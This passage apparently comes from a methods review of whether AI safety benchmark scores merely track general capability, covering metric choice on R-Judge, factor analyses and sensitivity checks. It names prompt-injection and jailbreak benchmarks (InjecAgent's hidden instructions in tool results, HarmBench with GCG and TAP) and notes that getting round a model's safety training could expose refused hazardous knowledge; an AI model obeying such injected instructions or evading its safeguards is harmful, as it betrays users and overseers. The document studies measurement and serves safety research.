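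The same contrast appears among base models, where the correlations are 98.6% for the Brier score and 2.5% for calibration error, and among image classifiers, where they are 98.5% and 15.2%. The 20.1% figure for chat models is imprecise, since its 95% Fisher interval with 26 models runs from −20% to 55%, but sampling error could not explain the gap between it and the correlation for the Brier score.

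Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration in comparisons of calibration methods on a single model. But they call it highly misleading for comparing different models, and recommend calibration error for both kinds of comparison.

### Three ways to score R-Judge

The audit of agent benchmarks found a similar contrast in R-Judge, where a model labels stored records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues correlated three scores computed from the same labels with two capability tests across 20 models.

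| R-Judge score | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Labelling harmless records safe | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Balanced accuracy | Labelling both kinds of record correctly, with equal weight | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| F1 | Finding unsafe records without too many false alarms | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Under Ren and colleagues' 40% rule, R-Judge tracks capability when scored by balanced accuracy or F1, but looks separate from it when scored by specificity. This contrast remains when any one developer's models are left out, with the correlation with MMLU staying between 0.66 and 0.82 for balanced accuracy, well above the whole range for specificity.

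Specificity is the share of safe records that a model labels safe, so it doesn't measure how well the model detects unsafe ones. The share of unsafe records a model finds is twice its balanced accuracy minus its specificity, so it can be calculated from the published scores. GPT-4.1 nano has a higher specificity than the larger GPT-4.1 (0.79 against 0.61), but it finds only 39% of the unsafe records, while GPT-4.1 finds 91%. The smaller model's specificity is higher largely because it labels more records safe, whatever they contain.

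F1, the benchmark's official score, has the opposite weakness. Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the total, so a program that labels every record unsafe finds all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results score lower, even though all of them can distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Balanced accuracy avoids both problems, because a program that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. It is the best of the three for measuring whether a model can recognise danger, and R-Judge scores measured this way largely follow scores for general knowledge. The low correlation for specificity mostly shows that models differ in how readily they label a case unsafe. Those differences matter to anyone who uses a model as a monitor, but the low correlation is weak evidence that recognising danger is separate from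 capability.

The choice of metric also affects conclusions about other kinds of safety. Across 20 models, after adjustment for capability, R-Judge specificity has a correlation of 0.37 with avoidance of harmful acts in the audit's fictional scenarios. The correlation is 0.04 when R-Judge is scored by balanced accuracy instead.

### Invalid answers, refusals and subsets

Researchers also have to decide how to treat invalid responses, in which a model gives no usable answer. On InjecAgent, where tool results contain hidden instructions, the share of valid responses ranged from 39% to 100% across models and tended to be higher for more capable ones. Wang and colleagues excluded invalid responses from the main score, but also published one score that counted them all as safe and another that counted them all as successful attacks.

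Comparing these figures with the GPQA scores that developers reported for the audit's 18 shared models gives a rough capabilities correlation for each rule. The correlation is 0.30 if invalid responses are left out, 0.23 if they count as safe and 0.56 if they count as successful attacks. Only the last rule would put InjecAgent above the 40% line. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, which gave valid responses to only 116 of 300 items, ranges from 12% to 74% depending on the rule.

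Refusals raise the same problem in tests of hazardous knowledge. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP. A model that has the knowledge but refuses to give it therefore gets the same score as one that lacks it. Both may be safe to deploy, but only the model that lacks the knowledge stays safe if someone gets round its safety training. If the most capable models refuse most often, this scoring rule will weaken the measured correlation between capability and hazardous knowledge.

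Even the choice of subset within one benchmark can change the correlation. HaluEval tests whether models recognise made-up content in three kinds of text. Among Ren and colleagues' chat models, its capabilities correlation is 89.1% for dialogue, 34.2% for summaries and 18.4% for answers to questions. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between dialogue and question answering, which is about three standard errors even under the least favourable assumption about how the two estimates are related.

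On RuLES, which tests whether models keep to rules they have been given, the correlation with capability falls from 41.6% on the basic cases to 16.1% on those where a user tries to trick the model. Sampling error could explain the difference, but a fixed cutoff of 40% would still classify the two sets of cases differently. Results vary less on MACHIAVELLI, where three scores for harmful behaviour in text games all correlate with capability at between −46% and −53%.

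### Which tests define capability

In the R-Judge results, MMLU gives a higher correlation than GPQA for all three scores. By the audit's published figures, noise makes up only about 3% of the variance in either test's scores, so measurement error is not the main reason for the difference. The two tests probably measure somewhat different things. The difference may also be due to chance, because with 20 models the Fisher interval around the GPQA correlation for balanced accuracy (0.49) runs from 0.06 to 0.77.

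Both capability tests lead to the same conclusion here. That will not always happen, because even closely related capability scores can have very different correlations with safety. In this case, the choice of safety metric mattered more than the choice of capability test.

The source of the scores can affect the results as much as the choice of benchmark. Wang and colleagues ran an exploratory principal component analysis of scores on MMLU, GPQA and the three main agent-safety benchmarks. When they replaced the developers' published figures for MMLU and GPQA with their own measurements, MMLU's correlation with the first component (its loading) rose from 0.42 to 0.74.

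The share of the variance in MMLU that the component accounts for is the square of the loading, and it rose from 18% to 55%. Wang and colleagues had required a loading of at least 0.6, so MMLU would have failed their check with the developers' figures. Developers can choose their own prompts and settings, which may add differences unrelated to ability. The evidence comes from one small analysis, but it suggests that a capability score compiled from company announcements could understate capabilities correlations.

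The twelve capability benchmarks in the 2024 study are also old. COPA dates from 2011, and ten of the other eleven appeared between 2016 and 2021. None of them tests programming or tool use, which matter for agents. If the best models now get nearly everything right on these benchmarks, a composite score may no longer rank those models reliably.

Standardising the scores could make this worse, because on a benchmark where all models score between 96% and 98%, small chance differences then count as much as real differences on other benchmarks. The principal component reduces the problem by giving less weight to benchmarks whose scores do not vary with the rest, but this helps less if many benchmarks have reached their ceiling, because few others remain.

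The available evidence does not show that these tests have stopped working for a broad pool of models. Five of the twelve (HellaSwag, MedQA, MMLU, MATH and GSM8K) were among Desai and colleagues' benchmarks, and all five passed the saturation check in 2026. But that check compares the best model with the median of a pool that includes many small models, so it does not show whether the tests can still separate the strongest models. Anyone computing a capability score for frontier models should run the check on those models alone and replace the tests that fail it.

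Researchers disagree about which benchmarks measure capability. Ren and colleagues counted GPQA as a safety benchmark, while Wang and colleagues used it to define capability. TruthfulQA is a safety benchmark in the 2024 study and a knowledge test in Desai and colleagues' study. These classifications affect claims about how many safety benchmarks correlate with capability.

### Recounting "around half"

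Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of AI safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability. The main text of their paper has 22 headline measures for chat models, counting the three subjects of WMDP and the two measures of calibration separately. All values are percentages.

| Correlation | Measures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or higher | Brier score 95.5, QuALITY 88.8, ETHICS 82.2, ANLI 81.5, TruthfulQA 81.2, MT-Bench 78.7, GPQA 77.7, AdvGLUE 65.5, Chatbot Arena 62.1, AdvGLUE++ 45.8 | 10 |
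| Between −40 and 40 | Discrim-Eval 33.2, CrowS-Pairs 28.5, calibration error 20.1, HarmBench with GCG −28.4, HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks −31.4, BBQ ambiguous −37.3 | 6 |
| −40 or lower | HarmBench with TAP −42.8, MACHIAVELLI −49.9, sycophancy −66.8, WMDP chemistry −81.1, WMDP cybersecurity −86.0, WMDP biosecurity −87.5 | 6 |

Ten of 22 is 45%, which fits "around half". But the share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark, how to count measures from the same source, and the cutoff.

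| Way of counting | Measures that track capability | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All measures, cutoff of 40 | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Without GPQA and QuALITY | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Also without MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena | 6 of 18 | 33% |
| All measures, with WMDP counted once | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| All measures, cutoff of 67.5 | 7 of 22 | 32% |
| All measures, ignoring the sign | 16 of 22 | 73% |

There is a good case for leaving out the question-answering tests GPQA and QuALITY. Researchers who study how to supervise AI systems use them as difficult material rather than as measures of model safety. Leaving out MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena is more debatable. They record which answers a language model or human voters rate best, and people tend to prefer competent answers.

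The argument for keeping all four is that Ren and colleagues wanted to examine what researchers present as safety work. If people cite a test as evidence of safety, its correlation with capability matters even if the test is a poor measure of safety. Dropping such tests would also remove some of the clearest examples of the problem. The full count is therefore better for judging how the field uses benchmarks, while the narrower count is better for judging how often tests of safety behaviour correlate with capability.

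The cutoff of 67.5 is the average correlation between two capability benchmarks in the same study, so a safety test that reaches it is at least as closely tied to capability as a typical capability test is. Ignoring the sign instead shows how often capability predicts the safety ranking in either direction, which it does for almost three quarters of the measures. This adds six measures, three of which are WMDP subjects, but without WMDP the share would still be 13 of 19, or 68%.

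Sampling error also makes all these counts uncertain. AdvGLUE++, at 45.8, has a Fisher interval of 9 to 72, and Discrim-Eval, at 33.2, is almost as close to the cutoff on the other side. Another set of 26 models could easily move either to a different row of the table.

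## Whether one capability factor exists to correlate with

A capabilities correlation reduces each model's general ability to one number. That loses little information if models that are better at one kind of task are usually better at the others. But if factual knowledge and skill with tools are separate abilities, a safety benchmark can correlate strongly with one and hardly at all with the other.

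Charles Spearman raised the same question about people in 1904. He noticed that scores on different mental tests correlate positively and proposed a single trait, general intelligence, to explain why. Researchers call an unobserved trait like this a latent factor and infer it from how test scores vary together.

In broad pools of language models, one factor dominates scores on capability benchmarks. Part of that factor reflects general progress over time, and there are signs of smaller factors besides it. Describing scores on safety benchmarks takes at least two factors, so safety is harder than capability to summarise in one number.

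### How researchers test for a single factor

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied the standard tests to data from a public leaderboard by Artificial Analysis, which itself runs every model through the same benchmarks. The data, from 6 July 2026, cover 421 model configurations, each one model at one reasoning-effort setting. The factor results use only the 96 configurations that have scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks with tools, and Zhu wanted to know whether these "economic" benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability.

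The simplest test is the share of variance that the first principal component explains, which is 79.4% here. This share mostly reflects how strongly the benchmarks correlate on average. If p benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the share is

(1 + (p − 1) × r) / p.

Twelve benchmarks with the average rank correlation in these data, 0.79, would give 81%.

Factor analysis excludes variance unique to one benchmark, including noise, and divides the shared variance among the factors. Zhu extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. If Zhu had extracted only one factor, it would have accounted for 100% by definition, so these percentages are not directly comparable between studies that extracted different numbers of factors.

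A large share of variance is also weak evidence on its own, because the first component explains more than an equal share even in random data. Parallel analysis measures how much more by generating many tables of random numbers, with as many models and benchmarks as the real data, and calculating the eigenvalues of each. It retains a factor only if the factor's eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the random eigenvalues at the same rank. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue is 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, and the second is 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis retains one factor.

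That is weaker evidence against a second factor than it seems. The eigenvalues of twelve standardised benchmarks add up to 12, so a first eigenvalue of 9.53 leaves only 2.47 for the other eleven. The second factor would have needed 64% of this remainder to pass. The random tables have no dominant factor, which leaves much more variance for their second eigenvalues.

Tests of model fit compare the observed correlations with those that a given number of factors would produce. Adding factors generally improves the fit, so these tests use a cutoff or a penalty for complexity. They can give a different number of factors from parallel analysis. On Zhu's data, the model with four factors had the best Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises every extra parameter.

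### Why a wide pool inflates the first factor

Suppose each of twelve benchmarks measures a different ability, and these abilities are unrelated among models of the same age. But newer models are better at everything, so each score is the sum of general progress and one specific ability. The table shows how much of the variance in scores the first principal component would explain in this invented case.

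| Spread of progress, relative to each specific ability | Correlation between benchmarks | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 0.80 | 82% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 54% |
| Half as large | 0.20 | 27% |
| None (all models equally advanced) | 0 | 8% |

A pool of models released over many years would seem to show one general ability, while a pool from a single month would show none, and both results would be correct for the same benchmarks. A wide range of model sizes has the same effect as a long time span if larger models are better at everything.

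Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives this as one reason for the high correlations between its benchmarks, which have a median of 0.73. Its scores for METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart rank similarly on almost any test. Its scores for Fiction.liveBench cover only models from December 2024 or later, so the rankings can differ more.

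A narrow pool of models can also hide a real factor. If every model has an ability, or none does, the scores do not vary with it, so correlations cannot reveal it.

Earlier studies found different numbers of factors, but they also used different models, tests and rules for counting. In the first factor study of language models, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) in 29 models' results on 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) tested 591 models on twelve tests and reported a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance. Their final factor model also had a second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) split the broad abilities further, using 60 models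 and 44 tasks. It found eight factors, according to Zhu, who argues that the number depends as much on the rule for keeping factors as on the data.

The choice of tests also affects which factors a study can find. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the conflicting results of Burnell and Ilić as an example of what happens when studies do not meet the preconditions for factor analysis. One precondition is that the tests cover most of the relevant aspects of intelligence. A set without tool-use tasks cannot reveal a separate factor for using tools.

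### Taking out the release date

The invented example suggests removing the effect of time and checking whether a general factor remains. Kearns did something similar for model size on another leaderboard. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Many developers of frontier models no longer publish their sizes, so Zhu used release dates instead. Date adjustment fits a straight line for each standardised benchmark,

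score = intercept + slope × release date + residual,

and repeats the factor analysis on the residuals, after standardising them again. A residual shows how much better or worse a model did than its date predicts.

Suppose two benchmarks each correlate at 0.70 with release date and at 0.79 with each other. Date accounts for 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 of their 0.79 correlation, and for 49% of the variance in each benchmark. The correlation after adjusting for date is (0.79 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.59. It would be zero if the benchmarks had only date in common.

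In the real data, the first factor's share of the shared variance fell 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% bootstrap interval that runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point drop.

The drop was larger when each base model counted only once rather than once for every reasoning setting. On the 89 base models with complete scores, the first factor's share fell by 24.1 points, from 90.2% to 66.1%. After adjustment, the first factor still accounts for more than half of the shared variance in both versions, and parallel analysis still retains one factor on the main set of 96 configurations. Comparing old models with new ones therefore does not fully explain why one factor dominates.

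Zhu predicted before the analysis that the drop would be at least 15 points, and reports that the prediction failed. The drop was only 0.1 points too small, which means little, especially as Zhu had based the 15-point threshold on a mistaken reading of Kearns's results.

On 58 models with known training compute, adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share of the variance by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3 points. Zhu attributes this to overlap between the two variables, since newer models also tend to use more compute. Overlap would explain why adding compute made little difference, but not why it made the drop smaller. A likelier reason is that the share is a ratio, so it can rise if adjusting for compute also removes variance from the second and third factors.

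Date adjustment also removes real improvement, as Zhu notes, because newer models are trained with better data and methods. The adjusted factor is the right one for choosing between models of the same age, and the unadjusted factor for studying how safety scores have changed as models have advanced.

### Predicting a missing benchmark

Zhu also tested whether several factors predict scores better than one general index does. Zhu predicted scores on each economic benchmark from the other eleven benchmarks, fitting the prediction rule on four fifths of the models and applying it to the remaining fifth.

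The average of the other eleven scores explained 77.1% of the variance in the missing benchmark, and three factors explained 80.8%. In standardised units, the three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 compared with the average (interval 0.019 to 0.055). They also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks by 0.048 on average.

The economic benchmarks do not form a separate factor under parallel analysis, but one index still misses something that helps predict them. Both results can hold because a factor must account for a lot of shared variance to pass parallel analysis, while the other test requires only a small but consistent improvement in prediction.

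The improvement does not show that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability, either. The other three economic benchmarks helped predict the missing one, and the gain was no larger than for academic benchmarks. The gain also depended on the prediction method. Three factors predicted better than the average with two linear methods, but much worse with two methods based on decision trees, possibly because 96 models are too few for the tree-based methods.

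When used alone, the first of the three factors explained only 11% of the variance in the missing benchmark, far less than the simple average did. This is probably because of rotation, which realigns factors so that each one matches a group of benchmarks. Rotation spreads general ability over all the factors, so the first one mostly describes one group. An average or an unrotated first principal component is a safer capability score.

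The three factors Zhu extracted from the date-adjusted scores roughly matched work with tools, academic knowledge and hard reasoning in physics. They are only a hypothesis, because parallel analysis did not support extracting more than one factor. The knowledge and physics factors correlated at 0.72. If a safety benchmark correlated at 0.60 with one of them, its correlation with the other could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.99, according to the bound for a changed capability score. If nothing else is known, the most likely value is 0.43.

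### A second dimension that follows one developer

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the scores behind the index. The first component explains about half of the variance and gives similar positive weights to tests of science, coding, mathematics and games.

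A parallel analysis gives borderline support for keeping the second component. Models score high on it if they are good at carrying out computer tasks as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest-scoring models, including GPT-5, are all from OpenAI.

A capability score with more agent tasks would therefore move Claude models up relative to OpenAI's. Claude models made few unsafe choices in *PropensityBench* and *AM-Bench*, so this could raise the correlation between capability and safety on such tests even if the safety scores stayed the same.

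The analysis filled in many missing scores using the five most similar models. This probably makes the models look more alike than they are, and could strengthen the first component. Even so, the first component's share of the variance is much lower than the 79.4% in Zhu's data, perhaps because Epoch AI's benchmarks are more varied.

### The case for keeping one capability score

Several studies have found that a single factor explains a large share of the variance in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Every benchmark was strongly related to that factor. The first component in Ren and colleagues' 2024 study explained a similar share. These results are not fully independent, because the 156 models' scores come from the same leaderboard that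 Zhu used.

The first factor also stays dominant under different ways of measuring correlation. In Zhu's data, it explains 74.5% of the shared variance with raw scores, 94.5% with ranks, and 91.8% after a transformation that stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. The rank result is the most relevant here because capabilities correlations use ranks.

Splitting capability into several scores also gives someone who wants a low correlation more to choose from. With three capability scores, every safety benchmark has three correlations. In a pool of 26 models, each of the three would be as imprecise as the single correlation they replaced.

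One capability score is therefore a reasonable summary for a pool of models with a wide range of ability. It is harder to justify for frontier models released within a few months of each other, because they differ less in general capability and developers' differing priorities account for more of the variance.

Even if one factor dominates benchmark scores, it does not explain why abilities rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds, though Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one.

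If truthfulness and mathematical ability rise together only because of developers' priorities, they could stop doing so as soon as a developer changed those priorities, so leaving truthfulness to capability researchers would be riskier.

### Eight safety benchmarks, at least two factors

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, asked how many factors lie behind safety scores. Item response theory is a family of statistical models, long used for human exams, that estimates test-takers' abilities and the properties of the questions from the same answers. In the version used here, the probability of a safe response depends on the model's ability θ, the question's difficulty b and its discrimination a, which is how sharply the probability changes around that difficulty:

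probability of a safe response = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each of eight safety benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 models with complete scores. They assessed fit with RMSEA and CFI. RMSEA measures how far the factor model's predicted correlations are from the observed ones, and values below 0.06 count as a close fit. CFI compares the factor model with one in which the benchmarks are unrelated, and values above 0.95 count as acceptable.

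| Factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | Poor (RMSEA 0.32) |
| 2 | 69% | Below the usual standard (CFI 0.88) |
| 3 | 77% | Acceptable (CFI 0.97) |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prefer three factors, but not all the criteria support that number. One form of parallel analysis retains three and another retains two, and RMSEA never indicates a close fit. In a separate analysis of all the individual questions, BIC is lowest with two factors. They therefore treat only "at least two" as a robust conclusion.

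| Factor | Benchmarks | What scored the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

The factor names are only labels for these groups. Do-Not-Answer, for example, tests refusal of harmful requests but is in the same group as TruthfulQA. The groups also match the scoring method exactly, so some benchmarks may belong together only because they share a type of judge, as with the answer formats in Desai and colleagues' comparison.

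A single figure for "safety against capability" is hard to interpret if safety has several factors. Refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated in this study, with a correlation of 0.01. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not correlate either with capability, so suppose that the correlations are −0.40 for refusal strictness and 0.60 for truthfulness. For a safety score that gives them weights v and w, the capabilities correlation would be

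(v × −0.40 + w × 0.60) / √(v² + w² + 2 × v × w × 0.01).

Weighting refusal and truthfulness equally gives a correlation of 0.14. A score with three parts refusal to one part truthfulness gives −0.19, and the reverse gives 0.44. Someone could choose these weights by accident, through the number of benchmarks of each kind they average. With the same models, only the score weighted toward truthfulness would cross Ren and colleagues' 40% line.

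Averaging is even worse when benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. OR-Bench-Hard tests over-refusal, and its scores correlate negatively with those of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (−0.67 to −0.77). A model that refuses more can gain on those two benchmarks and lose on OR-Bench-Hard, so the changes can offset each other in an average of the three. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard's scores raises the average correlation among the three from −0.18 to 0.78, but the combined score then measures how strict a model is, and stricter models are not always better.

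These factors also depend on which models are included. The full set of 192 models ranges from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, and 36 of them come from Alibaba. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not adjust for release date, so some of the shared variance could reflect changes in safety training over time.

### Capability and safety in one small pool

The agent audit ran a single principal component analysis on 18 models' scores from three safety benchmarks (R-Judge specificity, InjecAgent and AgentHarm) and two capability benchmarks (MMLU and GPQA). The first component explained 48.7% of the variance with ordinary correlations and 40.8% with rank correlations.

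Random data would come close to both figures. When Wang and colleagues shuffled each column of scores, which destroys any relation between them, the first eigenvalue was typically 1.71, or 34% of the variance. The parallel-analysis threshold was 2.18, or 43.6%. The component passes this threshold with ordinary correlations but not with ranks, where parallel analysis retains no factor. Both versions do, though, meet the rule the team set in advance, a share of at least 40%.

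The component's meaning also depends on Meta's three Llama models. In the full pool, AgentHarm safety has a loading of +0.33 and the other four scores have negative loadings, so capability and two of the safety scores seem to rise together as AgentHarm safety falls. Without the Llama models, AgentHarm's loading changes to −0.10, weakly in the same direction as the others.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* rightly makes no claim about latent factors based on this result. The result is also not evidence against a general capability factor, because only two of the five scores measure capability and 18 models are too few to distinguish a moderate factor from noise.

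## Sensitivity analyses that bound the dependence

A single capabilities correlation reflects one choice of model pool, benchmarks and metric. A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation under other defensible choices to show how much the result changes. Most of the seven steps below reuse scores the researcher already has, so they need no new model runs.

Several steps use the same example, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and developer-reported GPQA accuracy across 18 models in a table from *Safety, or Just Capability?*. AgentHarm safety is higher when a model completes less of each harmful task. The paper does not report this correlation, but its published scores give +0.11, with a Fisher interval of −0.37 to 0.55.

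### Step 1: leave out one model, then one developer

Recalculating the correlation with one model left out at a time shows whether the result depends on a single model. In the example, the 18 recalculated correlations range from −0.02 without Mistral Nemo to +0.29 without Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving out all of one developer's models at a time then shows whether the result depends on a single company.

| Developer removed | Models left | Correlation |
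|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | +0.11 |
| Mistral | 15 | −0.28 |
| OpenAI | 12 | −0.06 |
| Google | 17 | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | +0.10 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 17 | +0.13 |
| Amazon | 16 | +0.24 |
| Anthropic | 17 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 15 | +0.37 |

Mistral's three models are among the four least safe on AgentHarm and the seven weakest on GPQA, so they pull the correlation up. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B pulls it down because it has the second-lowest GPQA score and the highest safety score. Without either company's models, the correlation is 0.00, so their effects largely cancel in the full pool.

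Removing one developer's models at a time can miss a problem that two developers share. If both developers' models shift the correlation in the same direction, the result may hold when either developer is removed but disappear when both are.

### Step 2: recalculate on smaller sets of models

To test whether a smaller study would have reached the same conclusion, one can draw many sets of k models from the pool and look at the spread of the correlations. If the pool is small, a computer can compute the correlation for every set, since 18 models contain only 31,824 different sets of seven. Random sets of seven showed that chance could easily have produced the early trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm.

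The result looks more reassuring with larger sets. Wang and colleagues found that capability's correlations with task success and with avoidance of harmful acts differed by at least 0.5 in 97% of sets of ten models, 99% of sets of 12 and 100% of sets of 14. Some of that increase arises because larger sets overlap more, since two random sets of 14 from a pool of 20 share almost ten models on average, and there is only one possible set of 20.

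Differences between weak and strong models also don't show up in random sets, so it helps to split the pool by capability too. These are the nine models in the example with the highest GPQA scores, where rank 1 is the lowest.

| Model | GPQA (%) | GPQA rank | AgentHarm safety | Safety rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 49.1 | 1 | 0.60 | 5.5 | 20.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0 | 2 | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |
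| GPT-4.1 nano | 50.3 | 3 | 0.42 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6 | 4 | 0.47 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 59.1 | 5 | 0.61 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.0 | 6 | 0.51 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3 | 7 | 0.60 | 5.5 | 2.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3 | 8 | 0.62 | 8 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 77.2 | 9 | 0.77 | 9 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 33.5, so ρ = 1 − 201/720, or +0.72. For the nine models with the lowest GPQA scores, ρ is −0.07. Range restriction alone would make the correlation weaker in half the pool than in the whole, but here the correlation in the upper half is much stronger.

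Nine models in each half are too few to show that more capable models are safer above a certain level of capability. The Fisher intervals are 0.11 to 0.94 for the upper half and −0.70 to 0.62 for the lower, and the two correlations differ by only 1.7 standard errors.

Rounding also adds some doubt. Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4.1 tie at 0.60 in the published table, and the correlation of +0.72 could be anything from +0.67 to +0.77 depending on which model is ahead before rounding. The bottom of the GPQA ranking is uncertain too, because four models lie within 4.5 points of each other and a GPQA score in the audit's own runs typically had a standard error of 3.3 points.

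### Step 3: resample whole developers

A cluster bootstrap estimates how uncertain a correlation is when models from one developer resemble each other. For a pool with eight developers, it works as follows:

1. Draw eight developers at random, with repeats allowed.
2. Take all the models of each developer drawn, twice if the developer came up twice.
3. Calculate the correlation on this new pool.
4. Repeat many times and report the range of the middle 95% of results.

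Resampling eight developers with replacement can produce only 6,435 different combinations, few enough to calculate every one. Wang and colleagues ran an exhaustive analysis of this kind. About a third of resamples leave out any given developer, so a result that depends on one company gets a wide interval.

In one of the audit's comparisons, AgentHarm safety's correlation with jailbreak resistance is 0.59 higher than its correlation with avoidance of harmful acts, after adjustment for capability. Resampling individual models gives an interval of 0.07 to 1.10 for this difference, but resampling developers gives 0.00 to 1.10, which includes zero.

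The analyst also has to decide what counts as a cluster. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* resampled the 31 model families among its 53 models. Having more clusters makes the interval steadier, but resampling by family treats two families from one company as unrelated. An interval based on only eight or nine clusters is rough, and Wang and colleagues present theirs as a description rather than a formal test.

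### Step 4: partial and within-developer correlations

Two safety benchmarks may correlate only because both track capability. A partial rank correlation tests for this by converting all scores to ranks, predicting each benchmark's safety ranks from the capability ranks, and correlating the residuals. The same method can control for other variables, such as release date.

After this adjustment, the audit detected no relation between success on retail tasks and R-Judge specificity, InjecAgent or AgentHarm. The strongest of the three partial correlations was −0.23, for AgentHarm, with a developer-level interval of −0.79 to 0.23. But with 18 models, a correlation had to be about 0.62 or more to have an 80% chance of being detected, so the audit could easily have missed a moderate relation.

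The choice of whether to rank the residuals again in the last step changes which benchmark correlates more strongly with avoidance of harmful acts. On the 18 common models, Wang and colleagues ranked them again and found correlations of 0.41 with R-Judge specificity and 0.47 with InjecAgent. Without the second ranking, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.41.

Adjusting for a capability score removes only the effect of the capability that the score measures. MMLU and GPQA, for example, do not test skill with tools. If two agent benchmarks both depend on that skill, they can still correlate after the adjustment for that reason alone.

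Calculating the correlation separately for each developer shows whether the pooled figure describes any one company's models. In the example, the pooled correlation between AgentHarm safety and GPQA is +0.11, but the correlation is +1.00 across OpenAI's six models, −0.87 across Mistral's three and −1.00 across Meta's three.

Only the OpenAI result provides much information. A perfect order in either direction arises by chance one time in 360 with six models, but one time in three with only three models. The OpenAI result would be fairly strong evidence of a trend if OpenAI had been chosen in advance, but it was found by searching through several developers.

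OpenAI also supplies five of the nine models in the upper half of the pool, which helps explain the +0.72 correlation. Among the other four, the correlation is +0.80, but four models would reach that level by chance about one time in six.

### Step 5: leave out or replace capability benchmarks

Dropping the capability benchmarks one at a time shows whether the result depends on any one of them. This works for a capability score built from two or three tests, but it is a weak check on a large composite. If Ren and colleagues' twelve benchmarks counted equally and every pair correlated at the average of 0.675, removing one would leave a composite that correlates with the full one at 0.998. A correlation of 0.40 with safety would then stay between 0.35 and 0.45, by the bound for a changed capability score.

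A composite of two tests is much more sensitive to dropping one. If the two tests correlate at 0.80, dropping one could move the same 0.40 correlation to anywhere from 0.09 to 0.67. For a large composite, it is more informative to drop whole groups, such as all the mathematics tests, or to replace the composite with a different kind of measure.

Researchers also choose what a benchmark contains. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) treats each benchmark as a mixture of subjects, skills and formats, and finds that model rankings can change when researchers reweight or resample the mixture.

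It also helps to vary the capability benchmark and the set of models together. Wang and colleagues correlated R-Judge scores with MMLU and with GPQA, leaving out each of nine developers in turn.

| R-Judge score | Range with MMLU | Range with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 to 0.82 | 0.42 to 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.55 to 0.78 |
| Specificity | 0.04 to 0.32 | −0.24 to 0.21 |

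All the results for balanced accuracy and F1 are above Ren and colleagues' 40% line, and all those for specificity are below it. The conclusion that R-Judge's correlation with capability depends on the metric therefore holds when both changes are made together. But swapping one exam-style test for another does not show whether it would hold with a measure of programming or tool use.

### Step 6: bound the missing scores

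Models often lack a score for a reason. For example, an agent benchmark may fail to run on a model that handles tools badly. Leaving such models out could bias the correlation. To find out by how much, an analyst can fill in the missing scores with every possible value and record the lowest and highest correlations.

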